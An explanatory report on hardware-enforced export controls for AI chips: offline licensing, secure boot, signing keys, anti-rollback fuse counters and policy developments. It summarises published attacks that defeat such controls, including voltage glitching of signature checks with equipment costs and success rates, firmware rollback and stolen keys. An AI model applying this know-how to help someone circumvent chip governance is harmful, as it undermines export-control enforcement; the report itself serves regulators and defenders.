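# Firmware rollback, hardware trojans and counterfeit parts in governed AI chips

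## What a governed AI chip is and what it has to trust

A governed AI chip is an AI processor built to enforce a rule set by someone other than its owner, or to prove compliance with such a rule. For example, it might work only while it holds a current licence, or it might report which country it is in. Much of the interest in these chips comes from export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but an ordinary export control is hard to enforce once a chip has crossed the border and been resold, whereas a rule built into the chip stays with it.

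A governed AI chip is hard to secure because it has to keep enforcing a regulator's rule on the premises of the person the rule restrains. That person can open the server, swap parts and try as many times as they like. Most computer security is designed to protect an owner's machine from outsiders.

### Offline licensing

The most fully worked example is offline licensing, an idea from Aarne and colleagues and from Kulp and colleagues. Petrie (2024) turned it into a specific design in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*. A regulator issues each chip a licence, a small file containing the number of clock cycles (ticks of the signal that paces the circuits) the chip may run, that chip's device ID, and a licence ID that works as a serial number. The regulator signs the file cryptographically so the chip can detect forgery or alteration. Petrie's sample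 licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last a little under eight days at 1.5 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for a data-centre chip.

When the chip starts, it looks in its permanent memory for a licence and checks four things:

1. The device ID in the licence matches its own.
2. The licence ID is higher than any it has used before.
3. The allowance is a sensible number (not negative, for instance).
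4. The signature matches the regulator's public key, a copy of which sits in the chip's firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls it.

If all four hold, the chip records the licence ID as used, adds the allowance to a usage meter and runs normally while the meter counts down. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence. If it finds none, it returns an error and does no more computing.

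None of this needs a network connection, which is why it is called "offline". The owner of an isolated data centre could collect the device IDs and email them to the regulator. The regulator enforces the rules by withholding licences. If an inspector finds chips missing, the regulator stops licensing them, and whoever has them can use only the chips' remaining allowance.

In Petrie's design, a chip that loses power also loses the unused part of its licence. Saving the remainder would take memory that the chip can rewrite and the owner cannot. Otherwise, the owner could carry out a replay attack by copying the memory on Monday and restoring it on Friday to regain Monday's allowance. Signing the record would not prevent this, because Monday's record would also have a valid signature. For chips with no protected memory, Petrie suggests that the chip put a fresh random number in a request at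 each start-up and wait for the regulator to sign it. This makes old replies useless, but the regulator has to answer every time.

The design's main appeal is that it could be deployed quickly. Petrie guessed that a proof of concept would take three months, a sturdier version six, and a firmware update for chips already sold a year, compared with two to four years for a version built into new hardware. These were rough estimates, made without access to the chipmakers' private designs. But a firmware update could also remove the rule, so the design depends on controlling which firmware the chip will run.

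### Hashes, keys, signatures and fuses

That control starts with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length. Nvidia's start-up sequence uses SHA-384, which produces a 384-bit number. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash unpredictably, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A hash therefore identifies a file, but it isn't evidence of who made the file, since anyone can compute it.

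For that the maker needs a pair of keys, a private one it keeps secret and a public one it can hand to anybody. In RSA, the scheme Nvidia uses here, the public key is a pair of numbers (n, e) and the private key is a third number d, chosen so that raising a number to the power d and then to the power e, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time, gives back the original number. Leaving out some padding, the maker takes the firmware's hash h and computes the signature

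s = h^d mod n.

The chip computes its own hash of the firmware and checks that s^e mod n equals that hash. To forge a signature, an attacker would in practice have to steal d or factor n, which is about 3,000 bits long in Nvidia's case.

A valid signature means that somebody holding the private key approved this exact file at some point. The signature does not expire, so a release with a serious flaw remains correctly signed even after the maker fixes the flaw in the next release. It also does not show that the approval was honest. Petrie says the scheme could be attacked by someone who steals a signing key, or by an employee of the chip maker who slips a backdoor into the firmware. The proposed remedy for the regulator's own key is to require several regulators to sign each licence.

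The chip also needs to store some data that survives a restart and that its owner cannot edit. Designers often use fuses, one-time programmable bits on the silicon that nobody can normally reset. Fuses can hold a device ID or a fingerprint of the maker's public key, and a row of them can serve as a counter that only goes up. Some chips use such a counter to record the oldest firmware they may accept, and Petrie would prefer to use one to record used licences.

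### From the die to the server

The die, the piece of silicon that carries the chip's circuits, reaches buyers as part of a larger assembly. A packaging plant joins one or more dies to their memory inside a package, the housing that connects them to a circuit board. In large AI chips, a silicon interposer, a thin layer of wiring, usually links the dies. Another factory then mounts the package on a board with power regulators and dozens of smaller parts.

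One of those parts is flash memory, which keeps the firmware while the power is off. Flash is rewritable and is a separate component that an owner with a soldering iron can replace, so the chip has to check what it reads from it. The component that does the first check is called the root of trust. Its correct behaviour is assumed, and every later check depends on it. It may sit inside the processor or on a separate chip beside it, where it is called an external root of trust. Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) of the kind that trains most large AI models, has had both kinds. Petrie quotes Nvidia's product brief for one version of the H100, according to which a device called the CEC "authenticates the contents of the GPU firmware ROM" before the GPU may start from it.

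The board goes into a server that also contains a management controller. This small independent computer lets technicians switch the server on, monitor it and update its firmware remotely, even when the main processor is off. The main processor runs the operating system and the driver, the program through which other software uses the GPU. All of this belongs to the owner, so every licence, firmware update and report to a regulator passes through equipment that the regulator has no particular reason to trust.

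### How a recent Nvidia chip starts

Secure boot is a start-up sequence in which each stage checks the signature of the next before running it. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* sets out the order for Hopper, the generation of the H100, and for its successor Blackwell:

1. When power arrives, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a small processor inside the GPU, starts from read-only memory that nobody can change after manufacture. This is the internal root of trust, and it does not wait for the server's main processor.
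2. The driver waits until FSP has finished its own secure boot. It then sends FSP one message containing the location of the next piece of firmware, called FMC, with a SHA-384 hash, an RSA public key and a signature.
3. FSP verifies FMC and starts it.
4. FMC verifies and loads GSP-RM, the firmware that manages the GPU while it works.

On Ampere, the generation before Hopper, the driver had to manage several pieces of code across more than one small processor to reach the same point. The newer sequence leaves the owner's software much less to do.

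The driver gives FSP the firmware, its signature and the public key for checking that signature. Anyone can make a key pair and sign their own firmware, so the check shows that Nvidia signed the firmware only if FSP already holds a record of Nvidia's key and compares the supplied key with it. The documentation, which is written for driver developers, does not describe that comparison. It describes stored settings that can change without a change of firmware, including error correction and a confidential computing mode, which shields data on the GPU from the rest of the server. Two GPUs running identical signed code may therefore behave differently. If a licence rule depended on such a setting, a regulator would need assurance about the setting as well as the code.

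### Eight things that have to be true

Suppose a regulator claims that a certain chip cannot run without a licence. The claim rests on at least these premises.

1. The chip runs only firmware that its maker has signed. Otherwise the owner loads a copy with the licence check cut out.
2. It refuses every release older than the one that introduced the rule. Those releases carry good signatures and contain no licence check.
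3. Nobody can reset the record of the oldest acceptable release.
4. The external root of trust, if the design relies on one, really does guard the processor beside it. If it inspects one copy of the firmware while the processor loads another, it guards nothing.
5. An attestation, meaning a signed report by a device of its identity and the firmware it is running, comes from the component it names.
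6. Nobody added a circuit during packaging, assembly or transit.
7. The parts are what their markings say they are.
8. The chips that the owner reports are the chips the owner uses.

Some of these conditions depend on others. The second is useless without the third, and a chip that fails the first may report whatever its owner wants. The eighth is different because an owner can satisfy the other seven on a thousand licensed chips and still do the forbidden work on a thousand other chips elsewhere.

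Petrie deals mainly with the first three, plus attestation as a way for the regulator to confirm that the minimum version has gone up. The design gives tamper-proofing only medium importance and barely addresses the supply chain, which is reasonable for a proposal meant to ship within a year. Petrie also warns that an owner might interfere with the meter, use the chip in a way that avoids the usage check, or disable the halt. These risks are not on the list because they are faults in how a particular rule works, while the eight premises determine whether the rule is present on the hardware at all.

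### Who attacks, and at what price

The obvious attacker is the owner, who already has the chips, lawfully or not, and so doesn't need to break in. An owner with ten thousand chips can sacrifice fifty to experiments and has no deadline. A supplier, such as a packaging plant, board factory or freight company, has the parts only briefly, but it handles them in large numbers before the regulator's first check and could make the same change to all of them. A state can act as either owner or supplier, by owning data centres or pressuring companies within its borders, and it can pay for laboratories that most smugglers could not afford. It may also have the best chance of obtaining a signing key.

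For all of them, the cost of an attack has two parts. If F is the one-time cost of working the attack out and c is the cost of applying it to each chip, then attacking N chips costs F + cN. To use invented prices, one attack might need $3 million of research and then $20 a chip, so ten thousand chips would cost $3.2 million. Another might need only $200,000 of research but $15,000 of skilled labour a chip, so the same ten thousand would cost about $150 million. The second attack would look easier in a conference talk, but it is far less useful to anyone assembling a cluster. If it also ruins a $30,000 chip in one attempt out of five, the average attempt costs another $6,000, which widens the gap.

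Petrie, following Kulp and colleagues, puts protection against cheap, repeatable attacks first because offline licensing is mainly concerned with the training of very large AI models. That training takes thousands of chips, so a single GPU freed from its licensing controls contributes almost nothing to it. An altered firmware file that works everywhere costs almost nothing to use on each additional chip, whereas rewiring boards by hand adds a significant cost for each one. The important exception is an expensive attack on one unit that yields a secret shared by all the others, which is a good reason to give every component its own key.

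All eight premises can fail without anyone opening the die. Attackers who do open it strip away the package, photograph the circuits, place microscopic probes on the wires, or cut and rejoin them with an ion beam. They must work slowly, one chip at a time. A separate body of research covers these attacks and sabotage of the circuit design before the foundry makes the die. Fault injection makes a chip miscalculate by disturbing its power, clock or electromagnetic surroundings. It can often work from outside, so it counts among the attacks on an unopened die.

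### What exists and what is still a proposal

AI chips already use secure boot and attestation, but offline licensing is still a proposal. The closest thing to governance now deployed is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service introduced in 2025 as an optional tool. Wccftech reported then that it would show which country a chip was operating in, and that Nvidia had confirmed there was no kill switch. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI computing power) outside the United States, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

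Fleet Intelligence is a program on the owner's server that reads data from the GPUs and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. It works with Hopper and later generations, but according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), only Blackwell and its successor Vera Rubin add cryptographic attestation. For a Hopper chip, the only evidence therefore seems to be what software on the owner's own machine reports. Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It also plans physical inspections after delivery, though TechRadar noted in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* that the company had disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties. Fleet Intelligence can help to prove where a chip is, but it does not restrict where the chip can work.

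US law may soon require exporters to equip advanced AI chips with a mechanism for detecting diversion. The Chip Security Act, which members of the House of Representatives introduced in May 2025, would impose this requirement. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that the Senate would include the act in the annual defence bill. By 11 November the Senate's version of the bill included the act, but the Trump administration had not endorsed the act (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

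The last known obstacle in the negotiations between the two chambers was removed on 3 December. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include the Act in the final defence package with minimal changes. At the time, leaders had not released the package's text and Congress had not passed it. The Act is therefore not law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

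The industry has disagreed over whether chip tracking is feasible. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's people had told him privately they could do it. Foster has an interest in tracking being feasible and has nothing in writing, but Nvidia's decision two weeks later to impose a tracking tool on its customers lends his account some support.

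The Act would not require offline licensing under the wording that Huizenga (2026) offered for the House defence bill in June, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, though the final text may differ. The Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to impose the requirement, and it could accept any of several mechanisms: periodic on-site audits, periodic statements by a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, or location checks in which a chip exchanges signals with a trusted server. The bill calls the company statements "attestations", but they are promises by a firm, not reports signed by a device. The section does not direct the department to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. It does not ban either one, but Congress would not be ordering the halt that is central to Petrie's design.

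The department could make companies report evidence that someone had tried to disable or spoof a mechanism, and it would have to estimate what defeating the mechanisms "at-scale" would cost. The first estimate would be due two years after enactment, a year after the deadline for making the mechanisms compulsory.

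## Signed firmware and the faults that skip the signature check

The first condition for a governed chip is that it runs only firmware its maker has signed. A valid signature proves that firmware is authentic, meaning that it came from the maker and nobody has changed it. Authentic firmware may still be old or faulty, or lack the rule the chip is meant to enforce. A chipmaker might sign a test build for its own engineers, or a build for countries that need no licence, and a chip that checks only the signature would run either one.

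The signature check stops the easiest attack, in which the owner removes the licence check from the current firmware release and writes the modified version back to the board's flash memory.

### Why rewriting the flash fails

AMD's Epyc server processors show what happens to an owner who tries this. Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, describe the start-up sequence:

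1. A small security processor inside the chip starts from read-only memory (ROM), which is part of the silicon.
2. The ROM code loads AMD's public key from flash, hashes it and compares the result with a hash stored in the ROM.
3. If the two match, it uses the key to check the signature on the next stage, a small operating system, and runs it.
4. That stage checks and loads the firmware that does the security processor's everyday work.

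Altered firmware fails at step 3 or 4 because its signature no longer matches. The owner could sign it with their own private key and put the matching public key in flash, but step 2 would then fail because that key doesn't match the stored hash. Changing the hash would mean changing the silicon. Buhren and Krachenfels flipped one bit of the key in flash. The bit had no effect on signature checking, but the processor still stopped reading from flash and did not continue booting.

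Each stage checks only the next one, so whoever controls a stage controls everything after it, which makes the ROM, as the first stage, the most valuable target. The chain must also extend to the code that contains the rule. On Nvidia's Tegra X2, a chip for cars and robots, Nvidia signs the first stage after the ROM but lets the device maker decide whether the chip checks the stage after that. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) ran their own code at that later stage on a development board without having to defeat any protection. A licence check there would be worthless unless the device maker had turned on signature checking.

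### Stolen signing keys

An owner who has the maker's private firmware-signing key can sign altered firmware and doesn't need to skip the signature check. In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and leaked two of the company's code-signing certificates with their private keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows would still load drivers signed with them, and other criminals soon used them to sign malware. The leaked keys were for signing Windows software. A GPU checks its own firmware against a different key, so they couldn't be used to load altered firmware onto an Nvidia chip.

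In 2023, a gang stole private keys from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, and published them. Some were keys that MSI used to sign firmware for its computers. Others were for Intel Boot Guard, a secure boot scheme in which the computer maker burns a fingerprint of its public key into fuses at the factory. MSI cannot change the fingerprint in machines it has already sold, so those machines will go on accepting firmware signed with the leaked Boot Guard key.

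Attacking N chips costs F + cN, where F is the one-time cost and c is the cost per chip. A stolen firmware key reduces c to almost nothing. The maker can prepare by storing the fingerprints of several keys in each chip, then retire any key that leaks. But retiring a key usually requires updating every chip, and the owner of a governed chip has good reason not to install the update.

It is better to avoid losing the key, or to limit what its loss exposes. For the keys that sign licences, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) again recommends requiring several parties to sign together, along with tamper-resistant storage and different keys for different batches of chips. The same precautions would suit a firmware key. Separate keys for each batch would help most against an unnoticed theft, since they limit the damage even if nobody retires the stolen key.

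### Flaws in the boot ROM

Nobody can change code in ROM, which protects it from the owner but also prevents the maker from repairing it. The standard example is Nvidia's Tegra X1, the chip in the original Nintendo Switch. As Bittner and colleagues recount, the X1's boot code normally locks itself against reading just before the next stage starts. Several groups of researchers used a brief electrical disturbance to make the chip skip the instruction that sets the lock. They then read the code and found a bug that let them run unsigned software.

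The bug, which became public in 2018, was in the boot code that receives recovery software over USB. An attacker could exploit it with a cable and a program, without disturbing the chip electrically. The console's signature checks were still mathematically sound, but the attacker could take control before the chip reached them. Nvidia could fix the bug in new chips, but not in consoles people already owned.

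The later X2 partly fixes this. Its ROM code reads a set of fuses that can hold small patches, so Nvidia can make minor changes to the boot code without making new silicon. That helps with chips still in the factory, but for a governed chip already on the owner's premises, someone would still have to write the patch into the fuses.

### How a dip in voltage turns a refusal into an acceptance

A chip with sound boot code and a well-protected key can also accept the wrong firmware if it executes the code incorrectly. Transistors switch more slowly when their supply voltage falls, but the clock that paces them does not slow down. If the voltage dips briefly, some circuits won't finish their work before the next clock tick, and the processor will continue with a wrong value or miss an instruction.

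Much signature-checking code has roughly this shape:

1. Check the signature and record 1 for valid or 0 for invalid.
2. If the record is 0, jump to the error routine.
3. Run the firmware.

Suppose the signature is invalid and the processor skips the second instruction. The check has correctly identified the firmware as a forgery, but the processor runs it anyway because that is the next step. A fault could also change the recorded 0 to a 1, or corrupt the comparison itself. Engineers use the term "glitching" for injecting such faults through the supply voltage.

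Almost every attempt fails. The chip usually behaves normally or crashes, so the attacker resets it and tries again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success (p = 0.001), an attacker making 1,100 attempts an hour has about a two-thirds chance of succeeding within an hour and a 99% chance within four. A bank card might count failures and lock itself, but the owner of a chip that can restart without limit can keep trying.

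### AMD's secure processor

Those figures are close to what Buhren and Krachenfels measured on three generations of Epyc. They put their own public key in the flash, re-signed the firmware with the matching private key and lowered the voltage while the ROM code was comparing hashes. If the ROM accepted the key, every later signature check passed, because the firmware's signature was valid for that key.

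The equipment was a microcontroller costing about $30 and a flash programmer costing about $12. Each attempt took a little over three seconds. With the timing tuned to each processor, the attack worked 6 times in 4,653 attempts on the newest generation (0.13%) and 36 times in 18,309 on the oldest (0.20%). Buhren and Krachenfels give average waits for a success of 46.5 and 13.5 minutes, respectively. The second figure is about half what the success rate implies, and they warn that the successes were unevenly spread over time, so "under an hour" is a safer reading than the exact averages. Preparing the newest processor for attack took them less than four hours.

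The researchers gained control of the root of trust. On one machine they loaded security firmware that allowed a cloud customer's memory to be decrypted even though the customer had forbidden it. The machine's attestation reports would still have passed inspection, because altering this firmware did not change the measurements in them. The researchers also extracted the secret keys that the processors use to sign these reports. AMD acknowledged the findings but made no official statement about them.

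### Nvidia's Tegra X2

Bittner and colleagues bypassed the Tegra X2's signature check through a loader that Nvidia uses to test chips at the factory, which they found by reading the unprotected part of the boot ROM. The loader accepts code over a serial cable and verifies a simple checksum, which anyone can compute, instead of a signature. To keep customers out, the chip only checks two fuses that record whether it is a test unit. A single fault that makes the chip take the wrong branch in that check opens the loader.

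They used a development board, a programmable chip to control the timing, and a transistor to pull the voltage down. An automated search produced its first two successes after about eight hours. Once they had narrowed the timing, they could open the loader reliably in under ten seconds, and usually in under two. They do not give a success rate per attempt. After opening the loader, they read out the whole boot ROM and the keys that decrypt the next stage.

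Nvidia reproduced the attack and confirmed that it affected the X2 and earlier chips, but said all its newer Tegra chips had countermeasures. For chips already in use, it suggested making the board harder to work on, for example with tough epoxy or metal shielding. Bittner and colleagues point out that an attacker could move the chip to a board of their own design. They had also seen leaked boot code for a revised X1 that contained most of the standard software defences, which the X2 lacked, so Nvidia evidently knew how to write them.

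### What the defences are worth

Those software defences mostly work by checking each condition twice, so that skipping one instruction is no longer enough to bypass the check. The code can also store "valid" and "invalid" as long patterns that differ in many places, so that a stray error is unlikely to turn one into the other. It can count its own steps and stop if the total is wrong. Designers can add random delays, so that the attacker doesn't know when to inject the fault, and circuits that monitor the voltage and halt the chip if it dips.

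If two checks fail independently, each with a chance of one in a thousand, both fail together once in a million attempts. At 1,100 attempts an hour, that takes 38 days on average. With three such checks, it would take about a century. These estimates assume that an attacker cannot improve the odds of each fault separately, but experience with the RP2350 suggests that an attacker can.

The RP2350 is a small microcontroller that Raspberry Pi released in August 2024 with all these defences built in. The company offered $10,000 to anyone who could read a secret from a locked chip within a month. Nobody managed it, so it doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* describes the four winning entries and a fifth attack by Hextree, a security firm that it had hired. One winner, IOActive, read the memory cells directly with an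 ion beam, which belongs with attacks on an opened die. The other four attacks induced faults:

- Aedan Cullen cut power to the fuse memory at the right moment. The chip guards against this by reading a known value alongside its security settings, but the memory went on returning the last thing it had read, which was the known value. The guard checks passed, and the chip took the same value for its settings, which happened to turn debugging on.
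- Marius Muench used a voltage dip to change an ordinary restart command into one that runs code from an address of the attacker's choosing. The code that receives the command had protection against faults, but the code it passes the command to did not.
- Kévin Courdesses ground away part of the package and fired a laser at the back of the die, which made the chip compute its hash over a different, genuine piece of firmware.
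- Hextree used electromagnetic pulses to disturb two instructions in turn, and did so with what Raspberry Pi calls reasonable reliability.

The voltage detectors caught many dips, but Muench, Cullen and colleagues explain in *Security through Transparency* (2025) that the detectors were calibrated for the chip's normal clock speed, and the code Muench attacked runs on a slower clock. The detectors also sit at particular points on the die, so they can miss an electromagnetic pulse aimed elsewhere. Hextree found that an attacker could measure the random delays from outside the chip. Raspberry Pi says it has lowered its estimates of how well its detectors work, how hard it is to inject several faults when the timing is uncertain, and what laser equipment costs. According to Elektor, the chip's A4 revision fixes the flaws behind all four fault attacks.

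Game consoles offer a longer test, and a fairer one because their makers are also trying to restrain the machine's owner. Microsoft's original Xbox One went on sale in 2013 and resisted attack for more than twelve years. In March 2026 Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack that uses two voltage dips during one start-up. The first stops the chip from setting up its memory protection, and the second diverts it to his own code. Finding the right timing takes between about 100,000 and several million restarts, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*. Microsoft cannot patch the flaw because it is in the boot ROM, and a report quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* says the attack allows unsigned code at every level of the system. The attack works only on the original model, according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has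 finally been hacked* (2026).

Most AI chips stop being worth using in less than twelve years, so a defence that lasts that long might be enough. But a government that wanted ten thousand AI chips could put far more money and people into looking for a way around it than console hackers can.

These experiments show that voltage faults work on server processors and on one of Nvidia's embedded chips, and that chips with dedicated defences can still be compromised. None of the experiments was on a data-centre GPU, so they don't give a success rate for an H100 or its successors.

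### One chip at a time

The usual reason not to worry much about fault injection is that an attacker has to repeat it on every chip. This is a serious obstacle for the RP2350 attacks by Cullen and Courdesses, because both require irreversible changes that may destroy the chip, according to the *USENIX WOOT’25 Artifact Appendix* by Muench and colleagues.

The AMD attack is much easier to repeat. It is not safe to assume that the same equipment and labour would be enough for a GPU, but if they were, ten thousand boards would need $300,000 of microcontrollers and, at four hours per board, about twenty person-years of work. This effort would be a nuisance for a smuggler with a few hundred chips, but it would be a small part of the cost of a large cluster.

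However, the chip checks the signature again whenever it restarts, so the attacker has to leave the microcontroller attached and repeat the attack each time. An average wait of 46.5 minutes is tolerable on one machine, but across ten thousand machines, if the waits are random and independent, the last one would take nearly eight hours to start. Large training runs restart often enough for such delays to matter, though an attack as quick as the one on the X2 would hardly slow them down.

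More seriously, a successful fault on one chip may expose something that works on all the others. The boot code is the same in every chip of a model, and so are some of the keys that decrypt later stages. The maker's signing key is not exposed, because it was never on the chip. An attacker who reads out the boot code and the shared keys can look for ordinary software bugs, which is how a fault on a few Tegra X1 chips led to a method that needed only a cable. In the cost formula, the fault counted toward F, and c fell to almost nothing.

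Buhren and Krachenfels bought a processor to extract its unique report-signing key, which let them sign a false report about a machine they had never touched. They suggest deriving such keys from a hash of the running firmware, so that altered firmware would get a useless key. But every harmless update would also change the key.

The objection has some force against an owner who wants to run altered firmware on thousands of chips, since the fault must be repeated on each one. But a regulator should worry more about an owner who uses a handful of chips to find a bug or steal a chip's identity, and the objection has very little force in that case.

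### Thousands of checks instead of one

Petrie accepts that a physical attack on a single point could defeat his earlier firmware-based licensing, and proposes spreading the check across the die. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, each controlling a simple operation the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data. Every block has its own usage meter and random number for the regulator to sign, and it stops its part of the chip when the allowance runs out or the power goes off. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

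Petrie estimates that each block would need 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Each block would store only the regulator's public key, fixed in the wiring, so an attacker who read one out would learn no secret to use on other chips.

Whether this defeats glitching depends on what happens after a failed attempt. A voltage dip can reach many blocks at once, so identical blocks running in step might all fail together. Petrie would therefore randomise their timing and add detectors that wipe a block's allowance. Suppose an attacker could still free the blocks one by one, at one success per thousand attempts, and each freed block stayed free. Freeing five thousand blocks would take five million attempts, or about 14 hours at a hundred a second. But if a failed attempt crashes the chip, the restart resets every allowance to zero,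 and the attacker would need thousands of successes in a row, which is practically impossible.

Copying one design thousands of times would also copy any mistake in it. Petrie suggests mixing several designs, including some that use different cryptography or none. Someone who stole the regulator's private key could still license every block that relies on it, so protecting keys matters as much here as it does for firmware.

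Petrie proposes a design but reports no prototype. It also requires new chips, which take years to design, and replacing the chips already in use takes longer.

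## Firmware rollback and the counters that prevent it

Firmware rollback means loading an old release whose signature is still valid. Suppose a chipmaker ships release A, which has no licence check, and a year later release B, which has one. Both have valid signatures, so a chip that checks only the signature will start either. An owner with a saved copy of A can therefore escape the licence without a stolen key or a dip in voltage.

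Rollback differs from forgery, which the signature check catches, and from never installing the update. An owner who leaves A in place has rolled nothing back, and the chip cannot detect that B exists. Nothing on the chip can fix that, so the pressure to update has to come from outside the chip. Petrie suggests a legal order to update or, failing that, making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future chip purchases.

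AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) defines anti-rollback as methods for keeping out older firmware that contains "exploitable vulnerabilities". That definition is too narrow for a governed chip. A regulator would want the chip to refuse Release A even if it has no flaws, because it lacks the rule.

### The acceptance rule

The usual defence needs two numbers. The maker puts a security version number in each release, and the chip keeps an anti-rollback counter, a stored number that can only rise. If s is the release's security version and c is the counter, the chip starts the release only if

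the signature is valid and s ≥ c.

After a successful start, the chip may raise the counter to match:

c ← max(c, s).

Suppose firmware A has security version 4 and firmware B has security version 5. A chip whose counter is at 4 will run either. Once B has started and the counter has risen to 5, the chip refuses A because A's version is lower than the counter.

The maker has to sign the version number together with the code, or the owner could change A's number to 5. Nvidia's *Ratcheting*, part of the manual for DRIVE OS (its system software for self-driving cars), describes storing the number in the signed part of a header at the front of each file. The chip also has to accept a number equal to the stored value. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on building rules into AI hardware, describes rollback protection as requiring a version number "greater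 than" the stored value. Taken literally, that would make a chip refuse B the second time it started.

Any release numbered above the counter also passes the check, so that updates can be installed. The counter therefore doesn't protect against a bad new release until the maker has published a better one and raised the minimum.

A check by the code that loads the firmware is stronger than a check by the firmware itself, because a self-check is part of the release that the chip is supposed to reject. Releases that predate the self-check don't have one. In DRIVE OS, the stage that loads a piece of firmware usually compares the numbers before running it, and some firmware also checks itself after it starts. For the code on one family of small embedded processors, Nvidia describes a self-check but lists the loader's check as still to be determined.

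### Security versions and ordinary version numbers

Unlike the ordinary version number, which changes with every release, the security version changes only when the maker wants to block all older releases. A maker could publish ten releases with security version 5, and owners could move freely among them, which is useful when an update slows a machine down. For a governed chip, any release that introduces or tightens a rule has to raise the security version, even if it fixes no flaw.

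Outsiders mostly see ordinary version numbers. Nvidia's *Version 25.10.1*, a set of release notes for its H100 and H200 servers, lists versions for about two dozen components, including 96.00.DA.00.0C for the H100's start-up firmware and 00.02.0192 for the external root of trust on the GPU tray. It doesn't list security versions, so someone comparing two such releases can see which is newer, but not whether a chip that has run the newer one would still accept the older.

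Nvidia sometimes warns customers that they cannot return to older firmware. Its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* covers HGX, the boards that carry the GPUs in large servers. The document says rollback to HGX firmware 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported" for customers who use Nvidia's confidential computing features with version 1.8.0 or later. Nvidia's *ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes* use the same phrase about downgrading a network card to releases before 40.45.1020.

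"Not supported" could mean that the hardware refuses the older firmware, or only that Nvidia won't help a customer who loads it. If the hardware refuses it, release 1.8.0 presumably raised a security version. A regulator would want Nvidia to state which meaning is correct and to supply a table listing the security version of every release.

### How fuses count

A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but never back, so a counter made of fuses can't use ordinary binary. In binary, 3 is 011 and 4 is 100, so going from 3 to 4 would require clearing two burned fuses. Counters that have to rise during a chip's life therefore use a thermometer code, in which the value is the number of burned fuses, so 0 through 3 are written as 0000, 0001, 0011 and 0111.

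DRIVE OS devices use both methods. For the first piece of firmware after the boot ROM, the factory burns a binary number between 0 and 127 into a row of seven fuses. This happens only once, and software in the field then burns fuses one at a time in a separate row of 32. The counter is the factory number plus the number of fuses burned in the second row, so a chip that left the factory at 3 and has had two increases is at 5 and can be increased 30 more times. Some other components have only 16 fuses for increases in the field.

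Each increase of the counter burns at least one fuse, so n fuses allow at most n increases, however the count is encoded. On the Orin models of Jetson, Nvidia's small computers for robots, the main counter has four rows of 32 fuses, and Nvidia's *Rollback Protection* gives a limit of 128 updates. After the last update, the maker can still publish signed firmware but cannot use that counter to block any more old releases.

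A limit of 128 increases is plenty for firmware, since the counter would last more than ten years even at one increase a month. A counter limited to 32 would last less than three years at that pace, though few makers would need to increase it that often.

A modern chip loads many separate pieces of firmware and doesn't have enough fuses to give each one its own counter. On Nvidia's Jetson, the fuse counter protects one signed configuration file, which lists the minimum version of everything loaded later. Nvidia gives the example of an attempt to downgrade UEFI, the firmware that starts the operating system, from version 3 to version 1. The file still lists 3 as the minimum, so start-up stops. To get past this check, an owner would need an older signed copy of the file, which the fuses would block.

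This works only if the developer raises the file's own version number whenever the list changes. Nvidia's update procedure includes this step, but if a developer forgot it, an owner could restore the old file and the old component together. The version check can run on Jetson without secure boot, but Nvidia strongly recommends turning on both. Without signature checks, an owner could edit the version numbers.

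### Who decides when a fuse burns

The acceptance rule does not specify who raises the counter or when. MITRE's *Firmware Rollback Protections* describes two arrangements. In the first, the boot ROM raises the counter automatically once a newer release has passed every check and loaded. In the second, the counter rises on command, which suits a company that wants to test an update for a few weeks before committing to it. This second arrangement is useless on a governed chip if the owner gives the command.

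In DRIVE OS, the counter can rise in the field only if the device maker has burned an opt-in fuse. Before raising it, the start-up software checks the supply voltages and the chip's temperature. If any of them is unsuitable for burning fuses, the machine starts anyway and tries again at the next start-up. That is sensible in a car, where a working computer matters more than updating the counter promptly. In a data centre, the owner controls the power and the cooling, so a governed AI chip with the same policy could run new firmware for months without its counter rising.

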